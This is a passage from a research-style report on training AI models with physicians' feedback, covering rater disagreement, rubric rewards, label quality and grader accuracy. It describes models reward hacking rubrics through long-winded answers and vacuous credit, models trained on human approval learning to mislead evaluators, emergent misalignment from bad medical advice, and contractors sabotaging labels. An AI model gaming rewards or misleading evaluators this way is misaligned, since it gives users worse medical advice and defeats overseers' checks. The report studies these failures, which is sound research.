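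A developer can give better raters more weight only if it knows who they are. If it measures competence by agreement with the group, it will penalise a specialist who notices what everyone else missed. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) proposes using the results of decisions to learn which experts do well in which kinds of case. That suits problems where results are known quickly, but a chatbot's developer rarely learns what happened to a user, and the effects of a response to a psychiatric question may take months to appear.

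Giving experts' ratings more weight may change very little. In Bentley's study, each panel of three included one psychologist with a doctorate, whom the researchers treated as the expert. The psychologist was outvoted in only 7 of 113 two-to-one splits, so always following the psychologist would have changed 7 of the 450 final ratings.

A related idea is to send each question to the person who knows most about it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested this with four simulated teachers, each reliable about a different part of a task. In a walking simulation, a system that asked a random teacher each time earned an average reward of 259, and one that asked the most expert teacher earned 890. In a pole-balancing simulation, the averages were 396 and 756, though results varied widely between runs.

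The system in the experiment had two advantages that a developer would not have. It was given each teacher's exact level of expertise on each question, and all the teachers wanted the same thing, so they disagreed only when someone made a mistake. Sending a question about a rash to a dermatologist could reduce such mistakes, but matching questions to specialists would not have helped Jafari's team, whose raters were all psychiatrists. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed more or less often when judging cases within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

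A developer can train the reward model to predict a range of scores instead of choosing one verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict both the average score and how much raters would vary around it. It predicted preferences as accurately as a standard reward model. When given two comparisons, only one of which had divided raters, it correctly identified the divisive one about 58% to 62% of the time, and another version did so 65% of the time. That is better than guessing, but too unreliable to be the only basis for choosing which responses a psychiatrist should review.

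A range of scores still doesn't show why the experts disagree. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start, then storing that outlook with each rating. The developer of a crisis service could then give more weight to ratings from the outlook that suits its users. The developer of a general chatbot can't choose an outlook in advance, because the next user may be in danger or only curious. The chatbot would need to recognise which is true during the conversation, which Jafari and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

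The last option is to show the user the disagreement. Singhal said that OpenAI doesn't want one or two experts to determine a model's answers, and that the model should express uncertainty where it exists. A doctor might present one treatment for simplicity, while a model could describe three to five and explain how limited the evidence is. This suits a patient with time to compare treatments, but for someone in immediate danger, a summary of psychiatrists' differing opinions would be worse than any of the responses they recommended. The option also doesn't work for some disagreements, such as whether a response should remind the user that it comes from an AI, because the response must either include the reminder or omit it.

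The training would have to reward such answers. Zhang and colleagues found that when a question was unclear, language models used as judges gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user to clarify. A model grader with this bias could teach a chatbot to list possibilities when a physician would ask a question.

Jafari and colleagues also recommend that the system behave more cautiously or involve a person when experts are likely to disagree. Human review would be valuable when someone is available in time. But greater caution would mostly mean following Expert A over the other two psychiatrists. Expert B's objection would still apply, because a user who finds a cautious response cold may close the chat and not try again.

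## What does the model learn from the experts' reward?

Even if experts agree completely on a reward, training only makes the model more likely to produce whatever earns it. A physician might award points for mentioning dehydration because a doctor who mentions it has usually thought about the patient. But a model can learn to mention dehydration in every answer, whether or not it matters. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

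Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish baby has ten criteria worth 5 points each. One requires the reply to explain when the baby needs a hospital, and the other nine cover minor subjects such as fluids, clothing and thermometers. A short reply that gets the hospital advice right and mentions fluids earns 10 points. A long one that covers all nine minor subjects but never mentions a hospital earns 45. Adding another paragraph is easier than judging the danger, so training on this rubric would push the model towards long-winded replies.

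### A better score and a worse answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions that typically had 20 to 30 criteria each, adding up the points in the usual way. When they sent the trained model only the message "My baby has a fever," it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physician-written criteria for the case. One required a clear referral that wasn't buried in text. The other required the model either to find out what it needed to know or to explain what to do in each likely situation.

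The researchers measured the model with two scores based on HealthBench. Coverage is their name for the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which assess whether the response gets the main decision right for the user. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Coverage rose and appropriateness fell in all three training runs and with a model twice the size.

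Scores therefore improved on one set of physicians' criteria but collapsed on another. This casts some doubt on the gains from rubric training in the experiments by Gunjal, Lyu and Zhu, because those teams reported ordinary HealthBench scores, which would not have revealed such a loss.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, did the scoring. Appropriateness also fell when two other models did the scoring, but by only 8 points with one of them, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared pairs of answers without a rubric, it chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of the pairs it could decide. GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

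The researchers could also see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding correct but unrequested material raised it by 22.7. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A developer could run this check cheaply on any rubric, including one written by experts.

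### Credit for things the response does not contain

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of reward hacking. The grader may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may leave out something important, so that even a perfect grader would reward a poor answer.

To study the first cause, they trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, they took the criteria the model had just begun to earn credit for and asked three leading models whether its responses really met them. The share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Larger models trained with the weak grader exploited it just as much.

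The graders' most common error was to mark a criterion with two requirements as met when the response met only one. They also inferred claims that the response never made, or accepted a response that was only on the right subject. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were much the same, so better graders seem to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

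Criteria written by physicians may be no harder to exploit than the model-generated criteria in that study. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with the physicians' own criteria. The reward rose during training, but scores from a stricter panel of three models fell. This happened with both GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the grader.

In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

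Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit. To measure it, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a physician's criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything the criterion required. Most of the responses still earned credit, 82.0% from GPT-4o-mini and 69.8% from GPT-5.4-mini. When GPT-5.5 removed only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%.

Such errors can reverse what the model learns. In the earlier example of a father with chest pain, reply 3 never advised emergency care and had an advantage of −1.30. If the grader wrongly credited it with that advice, it would score 15 points instead of 5, and its advantage would be +0.38. Training would then make reply 3 more likely, even though the physician gave the most points for advising emergency care.

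### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the second cause still had an effect with the stronger grader. When the three leading models compared answers using the rubric, they chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the medical prompts, but without the rubric they chose the original model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

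The criteria gave 90.2% of their points for including something and only 8.6% for making true claims or leaving out something unwanted. In HealthBench, the second share is 22.5%, so the physicians' rubrics give more weight to faults but still mostly reward content. This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list what a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might mislead.

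These results are limited because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and because the judges who preferred the original model were language models. Physicians might mind the extra length less, but the loss of factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

### How well do the remedies work?

The most obvious remedy is a stronger grader. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising at the end of the run. Overall quality in medicine still fell with the stronger grader, but by 0.95 points instead of 2.26. The stronger grader costs much more to run, so developers are tempted to use weak ones.

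A developer could also stop training before the damage is done, if it knew when to stop. A weak grader's reward doesn't show when, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader. They sample answers from the model with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer as the model learns what the rubric asks for, and stop moving closer when it has no more to learn. This happened within 100 updates of the peak in the three-model panel's scores. However, the signal relies on the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

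*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up the points. Its remedy, ProRubric, sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups. A response earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure. For example, one training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts its 32 criteria into four groups, and a response gets no credit for recognising the emergency if it doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation.

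The researchers compared this with several other changes to the reward. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs for each trained version.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Points added up, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
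| Same criteria in groups, without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a criterion for staying on the point | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Neither shortening the answers nor making the weights heavier helped, which suggests that asking physicians for better weights may not solve the problem. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points. It did no better than the simpler method of having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall mark, which Gunjal's team also tried. Neither method came close to the untrained model, partly because points still add up across the groups. ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

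The last row is relevant to a disagreement between the two studies. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to the way points are combined. The latter's results support both explanations. Adding one criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 even when the points were simply added up. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' test. But experts could reasonably write such a criterion, and combining it with grouping recovered about three fifths of the loss.

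Imitation avoided the loss altogether. The researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate a published set of answers, each the best of six according to its rubric. This copy scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and about the same as ProRubric for coverage. Imitation had done much worse in Gunjal's experiment, but there the model copied experts' own answers rather than answers chosen for their scores. Outside medicine, imitation reduced the larger model's accuracy on the GPQA science test by 12 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 7. Still, a developer worried about reward hacking could use a rubric to select examples for imitation instead of as a reward.

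MetaRubric tackles vacuous credit. Its grader scores each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. A second, small model must also be able to answer factual questions about the case using only the response. Between stages of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained keeps failing, and rewords criteria that proved ambiguous.

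MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO, depending on the model. On the accuracy part of HealthBench Hard, the gain was only 2.5 to 3.2 points. Other versions of the training algorithm achieved much of the gain without changing the rubric. With Qwen3-8B, for example, the best of them scored 76.6% on PubMedQA, compared with 76.8% for MetaRubric and 70.0% for GRPO. Fan and Yoon ran each version only once, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

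The method also changes whose judgement the reward represents. During training, it revised the wording or labelling of 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria. A language model proposed each revision, and the system accepted it only if it improved agreement with a reference panel and kept the original requirement. If that check works, the reward matches what the physicians meant more closely than their original wording did, but if it fails, the model is learning from criteria that no physician has approved.

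Another remedy, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs faults in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at every training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a grader so they can test whether an automated agent can tell from the training logs when the model starts exploiting them.

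### Can training make wrong answers more persuasive?

Replacing automated graders with people might not avoid these problems, because people can also be fooled, and a model trained on their approval might learn to fool them. The best-known evidence comes from a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024).

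Researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged whether the models' answers were right, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, though the answers were hardly any more accurate. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65.1% afterwards. In the programming task, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

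Later work casts doubt on this finding. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but it is still uncertain how often ordinary training leads models to do this.

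The original experiment would in any case be weak evidence about specialists. The evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in that time. A physician with an hour and access to the literature should be harder to fool. But physicians who review hundreds of responses work quickly, and they could easily miss an error among the extra material that rubric training encourages. To test this, specialists would have to work at their usual pace and judge responses with known errors, some written before training and some after.

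### Does good behaviour spread to other fields?

The model might also learn more than the experts intended. A model rewarded for admitting uncertainty about a diagnosis could become more honest about everything, or it could learn only to admit uncertainty when answering medical questions.

OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model generated conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. In one, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a study that the chatbot cited. The grading criteria reward the model for clearly withdrawing the claim.

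The researchers trained two copies of a model from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. They trained one only on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations. The second copy did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, cheating, safety and health among other things, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the second copy did significantly worse on three.

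A narrower experiment used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although its new training data contained no code.

The effect also worked in the other direction. The copy trained on all 12 fields improved on 9 of 10 evaluations of health and mental health. Another copy, trained without any conversations about health or science, made similar gains, including on tests that used physicians' rubrics.

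Another comparison shows that the content of the reward caused the improvement. The researchers trained a copy of the model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. This copy did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven.

The study provides evidence about transfer between fields, but it doesn't show that experts should write the reward, because nobody compared experts' criteria with anyone else's. The researchers took the traits from recurring concerns in AI safety research, and a language model produced the conversations. The researchers don't say who or what wrote the accompanying criteria, and they name no clinician as the author. In the acknowledgements, they thank Rebecca Soskin Hicks, who leads OpenAI's physician network, among others,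 for feedback and help.

A model can evidently score higher on physicians' rubrics without additional training on health, which also makes some other results harder to interpret. When a developer reports a higher score on such a test, the gain may come from general training in honesty or caution that no physician contributed to.

Some of the improvement came from the model refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of those 20 measured traits that the training had directly rewarded. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and on HealthBench it was 0.018. The training therefore seems to improve traits it didn't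 directly reward, but by less than the 0.11 average. On the 16 evaluations based on production traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points.

In a blog post about the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues add that OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training, and has noticed that models trained on a lot of it do especially well on tests of safety and benefit. They give no figures. If they are right, physicians' work could be improving ChatGPT's behaviour in subjects that no physician has reviewed.

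### Bad medical advice and lasting damage

The effects of harmful training can spread in the same way. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training a model to imitate the incorrect answers in any one field made it misbehave well beyond that field, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

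That last result gives developers a reason to employ specialists, who can catch subtle errors that other people miss. But it comes from training by imitation, and the researchers deliberately made every answer in the harmful sets wrong. An ordinary training set with a few mistakes might not have the same effect.

The spread also depends on the format of the advice, not just its content. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes experiments that kept the meaning of the bad advice but changed its format, for example by presenting it as code. The researchers compared the resulting changes inside the models, using a measure that is 1 for changes in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In one model, bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, while bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Two sets of bad advice may therefore do similar damage partly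 because both show people asking for help and getting it.

The damage is difficult to confine once such data is in the training set. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), earlier researchers tried several precautions during training, such as penalising the model for moving too far from the original or mixing in safe examples. None fully prevented the broad misbehaviour while preserving the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach.

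Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour, once learned, would survive an attempt to undo it. They first instructed both models to give poor medical guidance. The standard model's average score on five evaluations of health and mental health fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell less, from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to be careful and helpful improved both models by about the same amount, so the model trained on beneficial traits had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

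They then trained models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about values and goals | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

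The earlier training limited the damage outside medicine but protected the medical behaviour much less. An organisation that later trains the model on poor medical data could therefore undo much of what physicians contributed.

The comparison also doesn't show what caused the protection. The first model in the table had received no reinforcement learning, unlike the baseline in the rest of the study. Any large amount of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change, whether or not it rewards beneficial traits. The researchers acknowledge this. Repeating the test on the copy that received only standard reinforcement learning would resolve much of the uncertainty.

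## How are the experts, their labels and the automated grader checked?

A reward can be wrong because an expert lacks the claimed expertise, misreads the instructions or hands the work to a chatbot, or because a model grader misapplies a criterion that the expert wrote correctly. Developers and their suppliers check for all of these faults, but most of their checks are better at catching carelessness than mistakes that many raters share.

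### Choosing and instructing the raters

AI companies often hire specialists through intermediaries. Mercor, one of the largest, was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day by August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Applicants fill in a form, then an AI system gives them an interview tailored to their field, and Mercor's staff review the interview. Fortune (2026) found advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for experts in finance.

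An interview can show that an applicant knows the subject, and checking licences or degrees can expose an impostor, but neither shows how carefully the person will read after hundreds of responses in a week. A remote applicant might also get help from a chatbot during the interview. Even people with genuine qualifications may judge inconsistently, as the three hospital doctors' very different error counts showed.

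Trial tasks test applicants on the work itself. Applicants judge sample responses, and the developer compares their verdicts with its own, much as the InstructGPT team did when it selected contractors. This catches people who misunderstand the task, but not those who take care during the trial and rush afterwards. It also favours applicants who agree with the developer's staff, which is a drawback if the developer is hiring specialists to correct its staff.

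Written instructions prevent some misunderstandings, though probably fewer than developers hope. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether the wording of HealthBench's criteria explained physicians' disagreements. Physicians disagreed more often about criteria that required a value judgement than about those that required checking a fact. But this difference and two measures of length together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

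### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two investigations into the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. The first, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), draws on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts. In Project Lily, OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read users' conversations with ChatGPT. A contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of possible replies. The summary is a useful check because it lets a reviewer see whether a strange rating came from misreading the request.

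Under one guide, an excellent response understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also look for flattery and for replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as human. Any attentive reader can apply most of this standard. Some of the contractors may be nurses or lawyers, but they don't use that expertise to decide whether a reply sounds natural. Project Lily therefore shows how OpenAI uses general raters, but provides little evidence about the physicians in its health network.

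Protecting users' privacy affects how well contractors can judge. They don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier questions and where the user may live. Such context should help, since physicians disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked it. OpenAI also uses a filter to remove personal information from conversations, and acknowledges that it can remove too much or too little. If the filter deletes the name of a country, the contractor can't tell whether advice about emergency numbers is right. Confidentiality also makes outside checks difficult, because researchers can't regrade private conversations and the contractors were not allowed to talk to the press.

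### What the checks on labels catch

The standard protection against isolated mistakes is to give the same item to several raters. If three raters each make a mistake 20% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time. A vote can't correct a mistake that all three make. Most HealthBench judgements came from two physicians, so they can reveal a disagreement but there is no majority to settle it.

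Developers can also insert items whose answers they already know. These expose anyone who always picks at random between two responses, since the chance of getting ten right that way is about one in a thousand. But someone who guesses on only a fifth of the items and answers the rest correctly still gets about 90% right, and would probably keep the job. The items have to be clear enough to have an agreed answer, so they test attention better than expertise. If the answer key is wrong, a specialist who notices the error and answers correctly is marked down.

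Some projects, such as HelpSteer3, require a written reason for each choice. Reviewers can examine these reasons, but people can write a convincing one for a choice they never made. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people recruited online compared pairs of chatbot replies and explained some of their choices. Four times, the page secretly showed each person the reply they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One rejected a reply that called Lucifer a planet, then praised its accuracy after the swap. Explanations written after a swap were as long as the genuine ones and took as long to write.

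The participants were lay people judging everyday questions, and they saw only one reply while they wrote. In earlier experiments, people noticed such swaps more often when the swaps concerned their own moral views. A cardiologist would presumably notice if a dangerous recommendation were attributed to them. But when the choice is close, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the rater had a stable preference.

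The last step is removing bad data. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians whose grading was unusual, but discarding their votes lowered the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so removing a few unusual raters evidently does little for a carefully recruited group. Automatic correction can do more with a large, noisy dataset. When Xu and colleagues reversed the labels that a reward model contradicted, the resulting chat models improved more than those trained on the original labels. But automatic correction can also reverse a lone specialist's correct label.

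Software bugs can also corrupt labels. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, had a scoring bug that went unnoticed until someone inspected the data by hand, months after release. Fixing the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Contractors who let AI do the work

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), 404 Media's second investigation, describes what happens when raters break the rules. It draws on further documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people. Contractors may not use AI on the job, and two of the three said companies had dismissed people for it. One called it the surest way to lose the job and said reviewers had caught "tons" of people. Another admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter that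 mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Some Project Lily assignments paid more than $50 an hour, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), so low pay may not explain why contractors break the rule.

Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, too many em dashes and very fast completion. These reviewers may not use AI or any AI-detection tool themselves, on the grounds that such tools are unreliable. They must judge the overall pattern and must not tell the suspected person what raised the suspicion. This secrecy makes cheating harder to disguise, but it also makes a false accusation harder to answer for someone who just writes quickly or uses many dashes.

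Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor. The company replied that it hires people for their expertise and judgement, and that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. It also said that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Neither Mercor nor the contractors said how often this happens, so the reports show that the problem exists but not what share of the labels it affects.

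A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, described sabotaging the work by either choosing responses at random or picking the worst one on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

Developers pay specialists to label the cases that models get wrong. A contractor who copies a chatbot's answer on one of those cases gives the developer the model's mistake, recorded as an expert's judgement. AI-written labels can be right, and with clear criteria, language models sometimes agree with trained raters more closely than lay people do. But a developer could get those labels directly from a model for far less money, and would know that a model had written them.

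Copied labels also undermine the other checks. Two contractors who consult the same chatbot will agree with each other, which raises inter-rater reliability. They also tend to agree with a model grader, which makes the grader look more accurate than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a milder version of this among 410 crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions before labelling. The suggestions made the workers more confident, and they chose labels closer to the model's. When the researchers scored models against these labels, F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) rose by as much as 0.56 for some categories.

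The same influence could affect projects that use AI openly, such as those where physicians correct criteria drafted by a model. Asking physicians for their own view before they see the draft would reduce this influence.

Reviewers can look for an AI's style in a written critique, but not in a choice between two responses. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical check for such labels. It measures whether two workers' answers are still related after accounting for the answers a language model would give. Suppose a model prefers response A in a hundred comparisons. Two attentive physicians will often choose B in the same few because they noticed the same faults, while two people who copied the model will choose A every time. The method detected low-effort cheating in real datasets, but it needs several raters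 per item and could miss contractors who use the same chatbot if the developer didn't test for it.

### How many bad labels can a reward model tolerate?

A reward model can tolerate quite a lot of random error in its labels, and the Bradley-Terry formula shows why. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer response A to response B. If 10% of the labels are reversed at random, the share favouring A falls to 82% (90% of 90 plus 10% of 10). The table shows the gap in reward between A and B that the formula gives for each share.

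| Labels reversed | Recorded preference for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

A reward model trained on partly reversed labels still scores the better response above the worse one until half the labels are reversed, but the gap between the scores shrinks much sooner. A test of accuracy, which counts only how often the better response scores higher, will therefore show little damage. Wu found this pattern after reversing labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and training reward models of two sizes. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. Its average score gap halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

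Halving the gap need not halve the benefit of training. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so shrinking every gap by the same proportion leaves the advantages unchanged. The damage is greater when the developer adds this reward to others, or when the errors change which response scores higher. Some errors in Wu's experiment did change this. The smaller model trained with 10% of labels reversed disagreed with the clean version on about 11% of test pairs, and with 30% reversed it disagreed on about 20%. It also came to favour longer responses more strongly.

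On these figures, a few saboteurs would have little effect. Someone who picks between two responses at random is wrong about half the time, so random raters would have to supply about a third of all labels to make 16% of the total wrong. Raters who always picked the worse response would have to supply about a sixth. The contractor who doubted that sabotage made much difference was probably right, as long as few raters sabotaged their labels.

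Other experiments also find a gradual decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.843 on a standard test with clean labels, 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random, and 0.757 when half were. Methods that train a chat model directly on preference labels may be more sensitive to wrong labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that the performance of one such method, direct preference optimisation, drops rapidly as the share of reversed labels grows.

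Researchers disagree about how much errors in the answer key harm reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that results stay close to normal in most settings with up to 30% of the answers wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds measurable losses when 20% to 30% are wrong, and no safe level of error. The two findings are closer than the titles suggest, since a small loss can be measurable and still leave results close to normal.

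Random errors are easier to tolerate than systematic ones, however. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which a reward model's scores were furthest apart, most of the signal remained, but reversing the 30% on which the scores were closest nearly destroyed it. Developers hire specialists largely for difficult comparisons, so their mistakes may do more harm than the overall error rate suggests. Contractors who copy a chatbot also repeat the same mistakes. If 1% of a dataset concerns drug interactions and every one of those labels is wrong, the dataset can still be 99% accurate, but a model trained on it will learn dangerous advice about them.

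It is also hard to tell how many labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, are noisy. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. These figures mix real mistakes with honest disagreement, and a developer shouldn't correct the two in the same way.

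### How well HealthBench's grader matches physicians

Even perfect labels and criteria need an accurate grader. OpenAI compared the judgements of HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, with those of physicians on whether responses met the test's 34 shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report the result as a macro F1 of 0.709. F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Macro F1 is more informative than accuracy here because a grader that always answered "met" would be right in 77% of cases but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

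Agreement between the grader and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the judgements and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely (0.707) than they agreed with one another (0.681). The researchers had no clinicians to score Google's AI-written search summaries, so they relied on the grader for 41,180 decisions. Any fault in the grader also affects studies like theirs.

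Matching physicians this well shows that the grader is a reasonable substitute for one of them, but not that it is right. Suppose that in every case, eight in ten physicians would say a criterion is met. Two physicians chosen at random would agree 68% of the time, while a grader that always gave the majority's answer would agree with a random physician 80% of the time. Yet that grader's answer would never match the two dissenters', even if only they had noticed a dangerous interaction.

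The comparison also covered only the shared criteria, but most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, offers some evidence about more specific criteria. Three model graders and a panel of physicians applied 1,797 criteria to the same responses, and the graders agreed with the panel about as well as with one another. But GPT-5 agreed with the physicians less on criteria that award points (0.768, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on those that deduct them (0.920), apparently because the physicians awarded points more readily.

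Graders also differ in strictness. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave all 11 models they compared credit less often than a grader they had aligned with physicians, and that the ranking of some models changed. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests graders on instructions outside medicine, finds that even widely used graders struggle with hard cases. An average level of agreement can hide poor performance on these cases.

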